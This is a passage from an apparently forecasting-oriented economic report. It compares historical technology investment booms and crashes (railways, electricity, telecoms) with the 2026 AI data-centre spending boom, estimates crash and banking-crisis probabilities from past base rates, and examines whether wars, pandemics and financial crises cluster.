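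Estimates of the industry's debt vary with the date and the countries included. During the crash, InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the debt at $650 billion and reported that companies had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year. In October 2002, Powell (2002), the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, cited estimates of nearly $1 trillion in debt, $2 trillion in lost market value and almost 500,000 lost jobs. The network company Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which carried much of the country's internet traffic and had more than $100 billion of assets, followed in July in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

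WorldCom had also misled its competitors. People in the industry often repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. It was actually doubling roughly once a year. Sidak argues that rivals had reason to believe WorldCom's false reports, because traffic data were private and WorldCom dominated the market. He also argues that the reports encouraged them to build too much.

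Widely quoted estimates from the time of the crash, which put the share of long-distance fibre in use at 5% or less, overstate the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to a cable, so it makes sense for a company to lay many more strands than it needs at first. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* adds that planners generally expand a network when peak use reaches 70% of its active capacity, and that carriers keep some fibre in reserve. Companies also swapped and leased fibre, so several of them could list the same route as part of their networks. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds excessive expansion only in these shared routes, not in the ones each company owned.

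Internet traffic kept growing quickly after the crash. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2002 said that 80% of Americans could get broadband, even though more than half a million telecoms workers had lost their jobs.

### Electricity in the 1920s

American electric companies expanded rapidly in the 1920s, and about two-thirds of homes had electricity by 1930. Much of the money came through holding companies, which borrowed to buy shares in other companies, some of which had themselves borrowed to buy shares. The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell 89% between September 1929 and July 1932. Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932.

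Spending on new electrical construction peaked in 1930 and fell by more than four-fifths by 1933. The Great Depression caused much of the fall, so the electricity boom is weaker evidence about technology crashes than the railway and telecom booms. But electricity output fell only about 14% and passed its 1929 level by 1935. Investors had also been partly right about which companies would matter. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann 2015) cites evidence that companies with valuable patents gained more than others in the 1920s boom.

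| Boom | Share prices fell | By | Physical investment fell | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | July 1845 to October 1849 | 64% | 1847 to 1852 | 78% |
| US internet and telecoms | March 2000 to October 2002 | 78% | 2000 to 2003 | About 50% |
| US electricity | September 1929 to July 1932 | 89% | 1930 to 1933 | Over 80% |

Each of these falls in investment lasted past the one-year threshold for a shock that matters to AI. But all three booms are famous because they ended badly, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how often booms crash.

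### Industries that double in two years

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) avoided that problem in *Bubbles for Fama* by starting with the booms. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, which the paper defines as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

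| Two-year return, both in total and above the market | Cases | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% |

For comparison, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14%. Results were similar in other countries, where 53 of 107 booms ended in a crash. The economist Eugene Fama had argued that a steep rise in prices does not predict low returns, and on average he was right. After the 40 American booms, the average return over two years was zero, the same as for the market, because the industries that kept rising offset those that crashed. Even the industries that crashed had risen another 30% on average beforehand, so an investor who sold at the first sign of a boom would often have sold too early.

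Booms ended in crashes more often when prices had become more volatile, when their rise had accelerated, when many companies had issued new shares, and when young companies had gained the most.

Industries often boom and crash together, so the 40 cases are not independent. The 21 crashes came in about eight waves. Five of the crashes were in the wave that began in 2000 and four were in the wave of 1929.

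A reasonable selection of industries built on fairly new technology is cars, chemicals, electrical equipment, utilities, aircraft, drugs, instruments, electronics, and computer hardware and software. These industries had 16 of the 40 booms. Eight of these booms crashed, all in 1929 or after 1999. The other eight, including four in aircraft and two in software, came in six other periods and did not crash within two years. The crash rate for technology booms is therefore 50% if each boom counts separately and 25% if each period counts once.

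### National markets that double and then halve

Goetzmann reached a much less alarming conclusion from 43 national stock markets, some with data going back to 1900. He found 72 cases in which a market doubled in a single year. The market lost half its value the following year in only three of those cases. Five years after the boom, it stood at less than half its boom level in 11 cases (15%) and had at least doubled again in about a quarter.

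He also counted 460 cases in which a market doubled over three years, a definition that includes the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Five years later, 10% of these markets had lost at least half their value, compared with 6% of markets in general.

The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they measure crashes differently. Greenwood and colleagues measure the fall from the highest point, while Goetzmann compares the price at the end of a fixed period with the price at the end of the boom. Computer hardware shares qualified as a boom in March 1999, rose another 113%, and then fell 68%. That is an obvious crash, but two years after March 1999 the shares were down only 32%, so they would not have halved by Goetzmann's measure. Only eight of the 40 American industry booms had lost half their value after two years, which gives a crash rate of 20% instead of 53%.

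The other reason is that a national market contains many industries, and some usually hold up when others collapse. To count as a boom, an industry's rise also had to beat the market by a wide margin, which limits the sample to the most extreme cases.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry study with data from 1871 to 1938 and found a very similar result for average returns. They see a boom mostly as a sign of volatility, which makes both a crash and another boom more likely. Greenwood and colleagues disagree in part, because they find that a boom raises the risk of a crash even when they compare industries with the same volatility, and that it does not raise the chance of another large gain.

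The fall from the peak is the better measure for forecasting technology funding, because a company that needs to sell shares after a 68% fall raises much less money, even if its earliest investors are still ahead. The 53% figure is therefore more relevant than Goetzmann's 10%, although a fall in share prices does not always stop construction.

### Three explanations and their problems

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that prices can rise and crash even if investors are rational. Uncertainty about how productive a new technology will be raises share prices, because the gains from success can be much larger than the losses from failure. Suppose a company's profits are equally likely to grow by 0% or 20% a year. Its expected profits in ten years are 3.6 times their present level, compared with 2.6 times for a company certain to grow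 by 10% a year.

At first the risk is confined to a small industry, and investors can spread it by owning other shares. If the technology succeeds, the whole economy comes to depend on it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk. They then demand a higher return for bearing it, which pushes share prices down. In hindsight the rise and fall in prices looks like a bubble, even though investors made no mistake.

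Pástor and Veronesi found support for this in the early history of American railways. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested it on the British mania and found little evidence that a growing likelihood of large-scale adoption explained price movements. The theory also doesn't easily explain why costs ran 50% over plan and revenues fell a third short, which look more like mistakes than fair pricing of risk.

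In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez describes a cycle that she sees in five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. Investors first pour money into the new industry and build too much infrastructure. A crash follows, and then a longer period in which the rest of the economy learns to use what they built. The telecoms boom fits this pattern well, since later internet companies benefited from cheap fibre.

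British railways fit Perez's pattern of one frenzy and one crash per technology less neatly, because they had at least three investment booms, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. Odlyzko estimates that investment in each of the last two totalled 15% to 20% of one year's GDP. An investor who relied on the pattern in 1850 would not have expected the 1860s boom. Five cases are also too few to test a cycle, and Perez's phases vary too much in length to predict when the next crash will come.

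In *Boom and Bust* (2020), Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire. It needs money and credit as fuel, marketability (how easily people can buy and sell an asset) as oxygen, and speculation as heat. A new technology or a government policy can provide the spark. All of these were present in 1845. Interest rates were low, and investors traded certificates for shares in companies that Parliament had not yet approved.

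But the same ingredients are present much of the time. Investors in rich countries have been able to trade technology shares cheaply for decades, and credit has often been plentiful. To turn the theory into a probability, a forecaster would need to know how often all the ingredients were present and no bubble followed. A history of famous bubbles leaves out those cases, so the theory is more useful as a list of warning signs.

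### Why debt makes a crash worse

*Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) compares bubbles with and without credit booms, using data on share and house prices in 17 countries since 1870. Bubbles that came with rapid credit growth were more likely to end in a financial crisis, and were followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Housing bubbles financed by credit did the most damage.

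A fall in a company's share price makes its owners poorer but doesn't force anyone to default. When a borrower cannot repay a loan, the lender also takes a loss and may have to cut lending to healthy businesses. Borrowers who need cash sell whatever they can, which pushes down other asset prices and causes further defaults.

Railway investors paid for their shares in instalments, which, according to the website *Railway Mania*, amplified their gains and losses as borrowing would. Someone who had paid a £5 deposit on a £50 share lost the whole deposit if the price fell by 10%, and still owed £45. In 1847 the demands for instalments coincided with a poor harvest and helped to cause a panic that threatened the financial system.

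The American crash of 2000 did much less harm to the wider economy. Shareholders bore most of the losses in internet companies, and much of the telecoms debt was in bonds held by funds and insurers rather than bank loans. The recession of 2001 lasted eight months, and Laeven and Valencia list no American banking crisis for those years. Telecoms companies still cut investment by half. When a boom is financed largely by shares and bonds, the crash can therefore do serious damage to the industry but little to the wider economy.

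Equipment survives its owner's bankruptcy. In 2003 a Singapore company bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million, although the fibre network had cost many times that. The new owners of such networks had so little debt to repay that they could charge low prices. Low prices give competitors less reason to build another network, so the fall in investment can outlast the bankruptcies.

### The booms that history forgets

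People who look for lessons in past manias usually start with the famous ones, and a boom's fame depends partly on how it ended. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) focuses on the British railway mania of the 1830s, which was wildly speculative but made money for its investors. It was about half the size of the 1840s mania, and few histories mention it, which makes booms look more dangerous than they are. Even fewer discuss the boom of the 1860s, which involved about as much money as the 1840s mania and ended in a financial crisis, and leaving it out makes crashes look rarer than they are.

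Other technologies, such as antibiotics and shipping containers, changed medicine and trade without any famous mania, so histories of bubbles have no reason to include them. A forecaster estimating how often new technologies lead to a crash has to count them, but one who already sees a boom can leave them out and ask only how often booms crash. The industry data are better than any list of manias for estimating that rate, because they include forgotten booms in aircraft and software.

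Counting past technology crashes is the only available way to estimate the chance of one in a randomly chosen decade. The table starts in 1830, when modern passenger railways began, and uses the Jeffreys prior to calculate the plausible range. The longer list adds the British crash of 1866 and the US crashes of 1873 and 1893, all of which followed railway booms.

| Crashes counted since 1830 | Number | Chance per decade | Plausible range |
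|---|---|---|---|
| British railways in the 1840s, US electricity, US internet and telecoms | 3 | 14% | 5–30% |
| The same, plus the railway crashes of 1866, 1873 and 1893 | 6 | 26% | 14–43% |

Adding either figure to the chance of a global financial crisis would count some events twice, because the crashes of 1873, 1893 and 1929 were part of the same upheavals as the banking crises of those years. Only the crash of 2000 clearly happened without a banking panic, and the railway mania is a borderline case because of the panic of 1847. One or two such crashes in 197 years give a 5% to 10% chance per decade of a technology crash that a count of financial crises would miss.

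These rates are too low for a decade that begins in the middle of a boom. Once an industry's shares have doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, the chance of a crash in the next two years alone is between 25% and 50%, depending on whether booms in the same period count as one boom or several.

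## The AI investment boom compared with earlier booms

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI. That is over 2% of US output, a larger share than American telecoms companies spent at the height of the internet boom. Historical crash rates, adjusted for how companies are paying for this boom, suggest about a 30% chance that AI investment falls sharply within five years and a 40% chance within ten. A crash in AI share prices is more likely than a sharp fall in investment, and a banking crisis is much less likely.

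### Spending and revenue in 2026

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a tally of company results. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
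| Microsoft | About 45 | Over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 210 | Over 640 | 720–740 |

Amazon's figures also include warehouses, and some of the data centres are outside the United States. Fitzgerald expects the total to reach about $1 trillion in 2027 because the companies have told investors to expect large increases.

Revenue from AI is harder to measure because cloud companies combine it with revenue from their other services. Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, far less than others were spending on data centres to serve it. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had sales of $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025, almost ten times as much as three years earlier. But most of Nvidia's revenue comes from the cloud companies' capital spending, so it reflects how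 much they are building and doesn't show whether the data centres will be profitable.

### Cash, bonds and private credit

The four big cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, with plenty left over. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's $9 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and a stock of chips for sale, but the overall trend is clearly downward. As a group, the companies still covered their spending over the past twelve months, but they will probably have to borrow if they spend $1 trillion next year.

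Hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, sold less than 1% of new investment-grade bonds worldwide in 2024, but their share has since risen to 10%, according to Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Investment-grade bonds are those from borrowers that rating agencies consider safe.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown of the funding, using a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028. About 60% is equity, which includes the hyperscalers' own cash. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, provides about $800 billion, corporate bonds $200 billion, and bonds backed by data-centre income $150 billion. The projection dates from 2025, and the surge in bond sales since then suggests that its figure for corporate bonds is too low.

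Some data centres are financed with much more debt than the 40% average. Meta's Hyperion data centre will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion, or 90% of the cost. The debt matures in 2049, but Meta has agreed to rent the site for only four years at a time, starting in 2029. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. The lenders are therefore relying more on Meta's guarantee than on what the data centre will be worth after 20 years.

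Meta does not record the future rent or the guarantee as debt. The rating agency Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets.

Suppliers also fund their customers. For example, a chipmaker might buy shares in an AI company, which then orders chips from the chipmaker. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 such deals that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity alongside $650 billion of debt, and in return secured $1.4 trillion of future revenue. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its orders.

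Telecoms suppliers also financed their customers in the 1990s. Lucent, a network equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by 2000, and wrote off much of what it had lent when they went bankrupt. The AI deals are far larger, but the investors behind many of them are much richer than Lucent was.

### Size, prices and useful life

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in March that AI construction would average 2.8% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032. By October he had raised this to 3.6%, or more than $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The table compares both estimates with his averages for earlier American booms and Odlyzko's figures for the British railway mania.

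| Boom | Average share of GDP | Main source of money | Life of the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–50 | 4.0% | Shares paid for in instalments | Many decades |
| US railways, 1865–90 | 2.4% | Bonds and shares | Many decades |
| US electricity, 1905–25 | 1.1% | Bonds and shares | Decades |
| US telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Bonds and shares | Decades for fibre |
| AI, projected to 2032 | 2.8–3.6% | Company cash, bonds, private credit | Six years for servers |

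On these projections, the AI boom would be larger than any of the American booms but smaller than the British railway mania. The March estimate counts all the data centres that developers have announced or planned. Developers have abandoned about a third of planned projects in the past. If they did so again, the average would fall to 1.9%, below the American railways, and a crash would lower it too. The 3.6% therefore measures what companies hope to build, and this year's spending of just over 2% is a more solid basis for comparison.

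Share prices are harder to compare because nobody agrees on which companies make up the AI industry. Nvidia's shares rose more than tenfold in five years, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*. Shares in Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, rose more than thirtyfold in the five years to March 2000. The IMF also thinks shares are less overvalued now than before the dot-com crash because profits are stronger.

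But the American stock market is now much bigger relative to the economy. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) puts the value of American shares at 226% of GDP, up from 132% in 2001. A 20% fall in share prices would now wipe out wealth equal to 45% of GDP. If all the shareholders were American and spent two cents less for every dollar they lost, consumption would fall by 0.9% of GDP.

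The clearest difference from earlier booms is that the equipment wears out sooner. About 65% of Google's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If a company bought the same number of servers every year for six years and then stopped, a third of them would reach the end of their six-year life within two years. Railway track and fibre outlasted many of the companies that laid them. A bankrupt AI company would leave behind buildings and power connections of lasting value, but newer chips would soon outclass the ones it left.

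### The market fall of October 2026

In the week of 12 October, chip shares fell as investors worried about rising borrowing costs and the profits of AI laboratories. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, also lost value, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock-market listings.

The largest companies barely changed their combined budget for 2026, which was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. Microsoft had cut its budget by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon's shares fell after its results because investors disliked the cost of AI. Amazon still expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive,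 Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund the plan.

A much larger fall had a similar result. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, yet Meta raised its capital spending from $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders could not stop him. A company that depends on new lenders every few months cannot ignore investors in this way. Both episodes suggest that a fall in share prices would first affect firms like CoreWeave, and that hyperscalers would cut their budgets only if the fall lasted or lenders also became less willing to lend.

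### How the official warnings changed

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought the AI investment boom might end in a bust but that a systemic crisis was unlikely. He saw no "enormous links from the debt channel", as BusinessWorld reported in *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. Two months later the Bank of England warned that American share valuations were, on some measures, close to their most stretched since the dot-com boom. It also expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to fund about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following five years.

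In April 2026 the IMF still thought an AI slowdown would probably have a modest effect on financial stability. But nervous investors were pulling money out of private credit that spring, and Blue Owl and several larger firms limited withdrawals from some of their funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. By October the IMF ranked an AI-driven fall in markets among the three main threats to financial stability. Gourinchas had based his reassurance on the small amount of debt, and companies have borrowed a great deal since then.

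The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* includes a scenario in which AI profits disappoint and investors lose confidence. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge, and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise have been about 3%, it would still be almost 2%, a serious slowdown but less severe than that of 2009. An earlier scenario, with only a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit, lowered global growth by 0.4%. The IMF does not assign a probability to either scenario.

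AI spending could fall even if the technology succeeds. In another of the IMF's October scenarios, AI delivers what its makers promise, but chip companies cannot keep up with orders, so inflation and interest rates rise. Higher rates would hurt the most indebted builders despite strong demand for their computing power.

In the adverse scenario of the IMF's October stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below the required level of capital, up from 18% a year earlier. This is evidence that banks have become less able to absorb a large shock of any kind. The scenario is not specific to an AI crash, so the test does not show how much banks would lose on data centres.

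A cut in AI spending would directly reduce American output by less than the headline sums suggest, because much of the equipment is imported. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Asian exporters would bear much of the loss. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

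American consumers are more exposed to the AI boom than they were to earlier booms. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the economy is vulnerable if the boom collapses, because rising share prices are driving consumption and AI accounts for almost all the growth in investment.

Other economists are less worried. Atsi Sheth of Moody's notes that the hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the economy's capacity in the long run without necessarily raising inflation, though he accepts there may be problems along the way. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is premature to call the sector a systemic risk. These views are compatible with a crash, since railways and the internet also raised productivity in the end, even though their investment booms ended in crashes.

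### From past crash rates to a forecast

Greenwood and colleagues' two-year crash rates are a starting point for estimating the risk to share prices. The rate is 14% in ordinary times and 25% or 50% after an extreme technology boom, depending on how one counts booms that happen together. A group of only AI chipmakers is much more likely to qualify as an extreme boom than one that includes Microsoft and Amazon, so the table also shows the result if AI does not qualify.

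The calculation uses the ordinary rate after the first two years. If the risk of a share-price crash in those two years is 25%, the chance of no crash in five years is 0.75 × 0.86^1.5, or 60%, so the chance of a crash is 40%.

The spending calculation assumes that any crash during the boom also cuts investment, as happened after 1929 and 2000. It uses the rate of technology crashes since 1830, 14% to 26% per decade.

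| Starting point | Shares crash within 5 years | Within 10 years | Spending falls within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme boom | 31% | 53% | 7–14% | 14–26% |
| Boom, 25% risk in two years | 40% | 59% | 28–32% | 34–41% |
| Boom, 50% risk in two years | 60% | 73% | 52–54% | 56–61% |

The middle row is the best guide to spending because it counts booms in the same period only once. But it is based on only two crashes in eight periods, so with a Jeffreys prior, the plausible range for the initial two-year risk is 8% to 54%, about as wide as the gap between the top and bottom rows.

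### Reasons to move the estimate

Several features of the AI boom are reasons to expect a lower chance that spending falls. The main builders are profitable, whereas many telecoms companies of the 1990s never were. They have also committed to future purchases, which for Google alone total $924 billion, more than four times its capital budget for 2026. Like the instalments that railway shareholders owed in the 1840s, these contracts could keep construction going for a year or two after share prices peak. A crash late in a five-year window might therefore not reduce spending until after the window closes.

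Shortages of electricity and chips make a glut less likely in the near term. A data centre can wait years for a connection to the grid, whereas a telecoms company could lay far more fibre than anyone needed. Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13% in the third quarter, after a long period in which they usually fell. The increase suggests that demand for computing power exceeds supply, though some buyers may be ordering early for fear of missing out.

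Debt is the strongest reason to expect a worse outcome. The hyperscalers' cash cushion has shrunk by 70% in a year, and weaker companies depend on lenders and on deals with their own suppliers. The yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point over the past year, which makes new borrowing more expensive. Baker reports that many economists blame AI borrowing for most of that rise, although he is not sure they are right. The risk is greater because servers last only six years, so a company must earn back their cost quickly or borrow again to replace them.

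These considerations roughly cancel out, so the middle row's estimates of about 30% within five years and 40% within ten seem reasonable for a fall in spending that lasts a year or more. Estimates from 10% to 55% are defensible for five years, and from 15% to 60% for ten. For share prices, estimates of 50% within five years and 65% within ten lie between those in the two boom rows.

The chance that a fall in spending leads to a banking crisis is the least certain number. Most technology crashes before 1933 came with banking panics, but the United States has since introduced deposit insurance, and the crash of 2000 caused no banking crisis. Based on that one crash alone, the Jeffreys prior gives a 25% chance. Private credit funds cannot suffer a run by ordinary depositors, and they can limit withdrawals, as they did this spring. But banks lend to those funds, so some losses could still reach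 the banks.

| Outcome | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 50% | 35% |
| Share prices crash but spending continues | 20% | 25% |
| Spending falls but banks stay sound | 22% | 30% |
| Spending falls and a banking crisis follows | 8% | 10% |

The 10% chance of a banking crisis overlaps heavily with the 12% chance per decade of a global financial crisis, so a forecaster should not add them.

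If share prices crash but spending holds up, AI progress would probably continue almost unchanged, as it did after 2022. A fall in spending would slow progress but not stop it. If the four companies halved their 2026 budgets, in line with the fall in telecoms investment after 2000, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, well above the $250 billion they spent in 2024. They would keep installing chips, but many would replace old ones, and computing power would grow much more slowly than AI forecasters assume.

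## Do wars, pandemics and financial crises come together?

The chance of at least one shock in a ten-year window depends on the probability of each kind of shock and on whether one makes the others more likely. There is good evidence that a great-power war can cause a financial crisis, but the evidence for other links is weaker. With typical estimates for the three shocks, the chance of at least one in ten years is 44% if they are independent and 42% if half of all great-power wars bring a global financial crisis. Clustering has a larger effect on the chance of several shocks in the same decade.

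### 1914 to 1945

The years from 1914 to 1945 included two world wars, the deadliest influenza pandemic on record and the worst global banking crisis. Of all periods, this one best supports the view that such shocks cause one another.

The approach of the First World War caused the financial crisis of July and August 1914. Roberts writes in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914* that markets hardly reacted to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June because diplomats had defused crises in each of the previous three summers. The panic began almost four weeks later, when Austria's ultimatum to Serbia became public. According to NatWest Group's *August 1914*, the panic spread across Europe because, as each stock exchange closed, investors sold in the nearest one still open. London's exchange closed on 31 July, four days before Britain entered the war. More than 50 countries and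 colonies had bank runs and market crashes.

Markets were calm before the ultimatum, and the main thing that changed in late July was the likelihood of war, which is strong evidence that the threat of war caused the crisis. The crisis also lacked the long build-up that usually precedes a banking panic, and Roberts suggests this is why a standard history of financial crises leaves it out. The United States had, by coincidence, been in recession since early 1913. In Britain, a four-day bank holiday, a freeze on many debts and an issue of new banknotes stopped the panic before any major institution failed.

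The First World War probably helped the 1918 influenza spread, since armies packed men into camps and troopships, but researchers still disagree about where the virus came from. India, far from the main fronts, had more deaths from it than any other country. The timing could easily be a coincidence. If influenza pandemics start about every 30 years, as in the simulation by Madhav and colleagues, there was a 29% chance that at least one would start during the ten years of the two world wars, even if war had no effect.

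The severity of the 1918 pandemic is harder to attribute to luck. If the most intense epidemic since 1600 had been equally likely to strike in any year, it would have had about a 2% chance of falling in those ten years. But by Goldstein's count, great powers were fighting each other in 60% of the years from 1495 to 1975, and no other war in that time came with a pandemic as intense.

The First World War contributed to the banking crises of 1931, more than a decade after it ended. War debts and reparations left Germany dependent on short-term foreign loans. The break-up of Austria-Hungary also weakened Creditanstalt, the Viennese bank whose collapse in May 1931 set off the European panic. However, American banks had begun failing in large numbers in 1930, mostly for domestic reasons.

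The link from the crises of 1931 to the Second World War is even weaker. The Nazi party's share of the German vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932. Almost half of that rise came before the German banking crisis of July 1931, so much of it was due to the wider depression. The depression was just as deep in the United States, which did not turn to conquest. Japanese officers had begun planning to seize Manchuria before Europe's banks failed.

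The link between the two world wars is more direct. Goldstein argues that the first exhausted both sides without settling which power would lead, so the contest resumed once economies recovered. He admits this explanation is ad hoc.

### Economic disasters since 1870

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa measured how often such shocks caused economic disasters, which they define as falls of at least 10% in GDP per person from peak to trough. The table covers 39 countries up to 2006.

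| Period or event | Disasters | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Spanish Civil War and late 1930s | 5 | 17% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After the Second World War | 30 | 17% |

More than half of the 169 disasters (94) fall between 1914 and 1945, which is less than a quarter of the period. The yearly rate in those years was about four times as high as in the other years. Each world war accounts for about 25 of the 94, so they are not 94 separate pieces of evidence for clustering.

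Barro and Ursúa estimate from their main sample of 36 countries that a country in normal times has just under a 4% chance of entering a disaster each year, or about 31% over ten years if the rate is constant. These figures are probably much too high for a rich country today. The 21 rich countries in the data had only six disasters after the Second World War, and the two largest were the American and British slumps that followed demobilisation.

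War makes disasters deeper as well as more common. In 112 cases where the data allow a comparison, GDP per person fell by an average of 27% in countries that were fighting and 13% in the rest. During the First World War, GDP per person also fell in neutral countries, by 26% in the Netherlands, 19% in Switzerland and 15% in Sweden. The United States did well economically in both world wars, but Barro and Ursúa warn against judging its prospects from its own history, which contains so few disasters that luck may explain the pattern.

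The effects of the influenza pandemic are harder to separate from those of the war. In their 2008 paper, Barro and Ursúa said only that the slumps of 1920–21 might reflect influenza. They later linked 13 of 158 national depressions to the pandemic, 23 to the First World War and 25 to the Second, as Marketplace (2009) reported.

The slumps after 1945 suggest cuts in military spending as another explanation. British output per person fell by 19% to its low point in 1921 and by 15% to its low point in 1947, when there was no pandemic. In the United States the falls were 12% and 16%. Both countries cut military spending after each war, which reduces GDP even if households are no worse off. American consumption, however, fell by 16% in the earlier slump and hardly at all in the later one, so the earlier slump also had some other cause, possibly influenza or the high interest rates of 1920.

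### 2020 to 2026

COVID-19, a surge in inflation and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine all began within about two years of each other. Only the pandemic counts under the base-rate definitions, because no great power fought another and no global financial crisis followed.

Laeven and Valencia list only two banking crises that began between 2020 and 2025, in Vietnam and Sri Lanka, and class both as borderline. At the average rate in their data since 1970, there would have been about 18. Later editions may add some that they missed, but nobody could have overlooked a wave of crises in the large economies.

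Besides the extra capital that banks have held since 2008, Laeven and Valencia credit tighter regulation, quick support from governments and central banks, and supervisors who applied some rules flexibly. They do not estimate how much each contributed. The split matters because in the next shock banks will probably still have their extra capital, but the shocks of these years left governments with more debt, so a second rescue would be harder to afford.

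Some of the shocks did cause others. Closed factories and government support during the pandemic pushed up prices, and the war then made energy and food more expensive. Central banks raised interest rates in response, which cut the value of the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank held and helped bring it down in 2023, but few other banks failed.

There is no good evidence that the pandemic led to the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and had backed a war in eastern Ukraine ever since.

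### Bursts of conflict between rivals

The gaps between the 95 wars in Clauset's data are consistent with a constant rate of war, with no clustering in time. The result was close, as the p-value was 0.13 and a value of 0.1 or less would have counted against a constant rate.

*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) looks at pairs of states instead. It measures 2,369 intervals between the end of one conflict and the start of the same pair's next, from 1816 to 2014. The conflicts include threats and displays of force as well as wars.

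The intervals between conflicts followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, over a range from 250 days to 55 years, rather than the exponential distribution that a constant rate would produce. Under that law, 61% of the intervals in the range are shorter than five years and 10% are longer than 25 years, compared with about 44% and 4% at a constant rate with the same average interval. Rivals therefore tend to clash again soon or not for a long time, and each year without a clash lowers the chance of one in the next.

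Pooling the pairs could produce this pattern by itself, because some pairs clash often and others rarely. To check, Okamoto and colleagues tested seven pairs with at least 20 intervals each. A power law was plausible for all seven, but they could rule out a constant rate for only three: the United States and China, the United States and Russia, and Iran and Iraq. The first two matter most here, but almost all of their conflicts were minor, so the result is better evidence about military crises than about great-power war.

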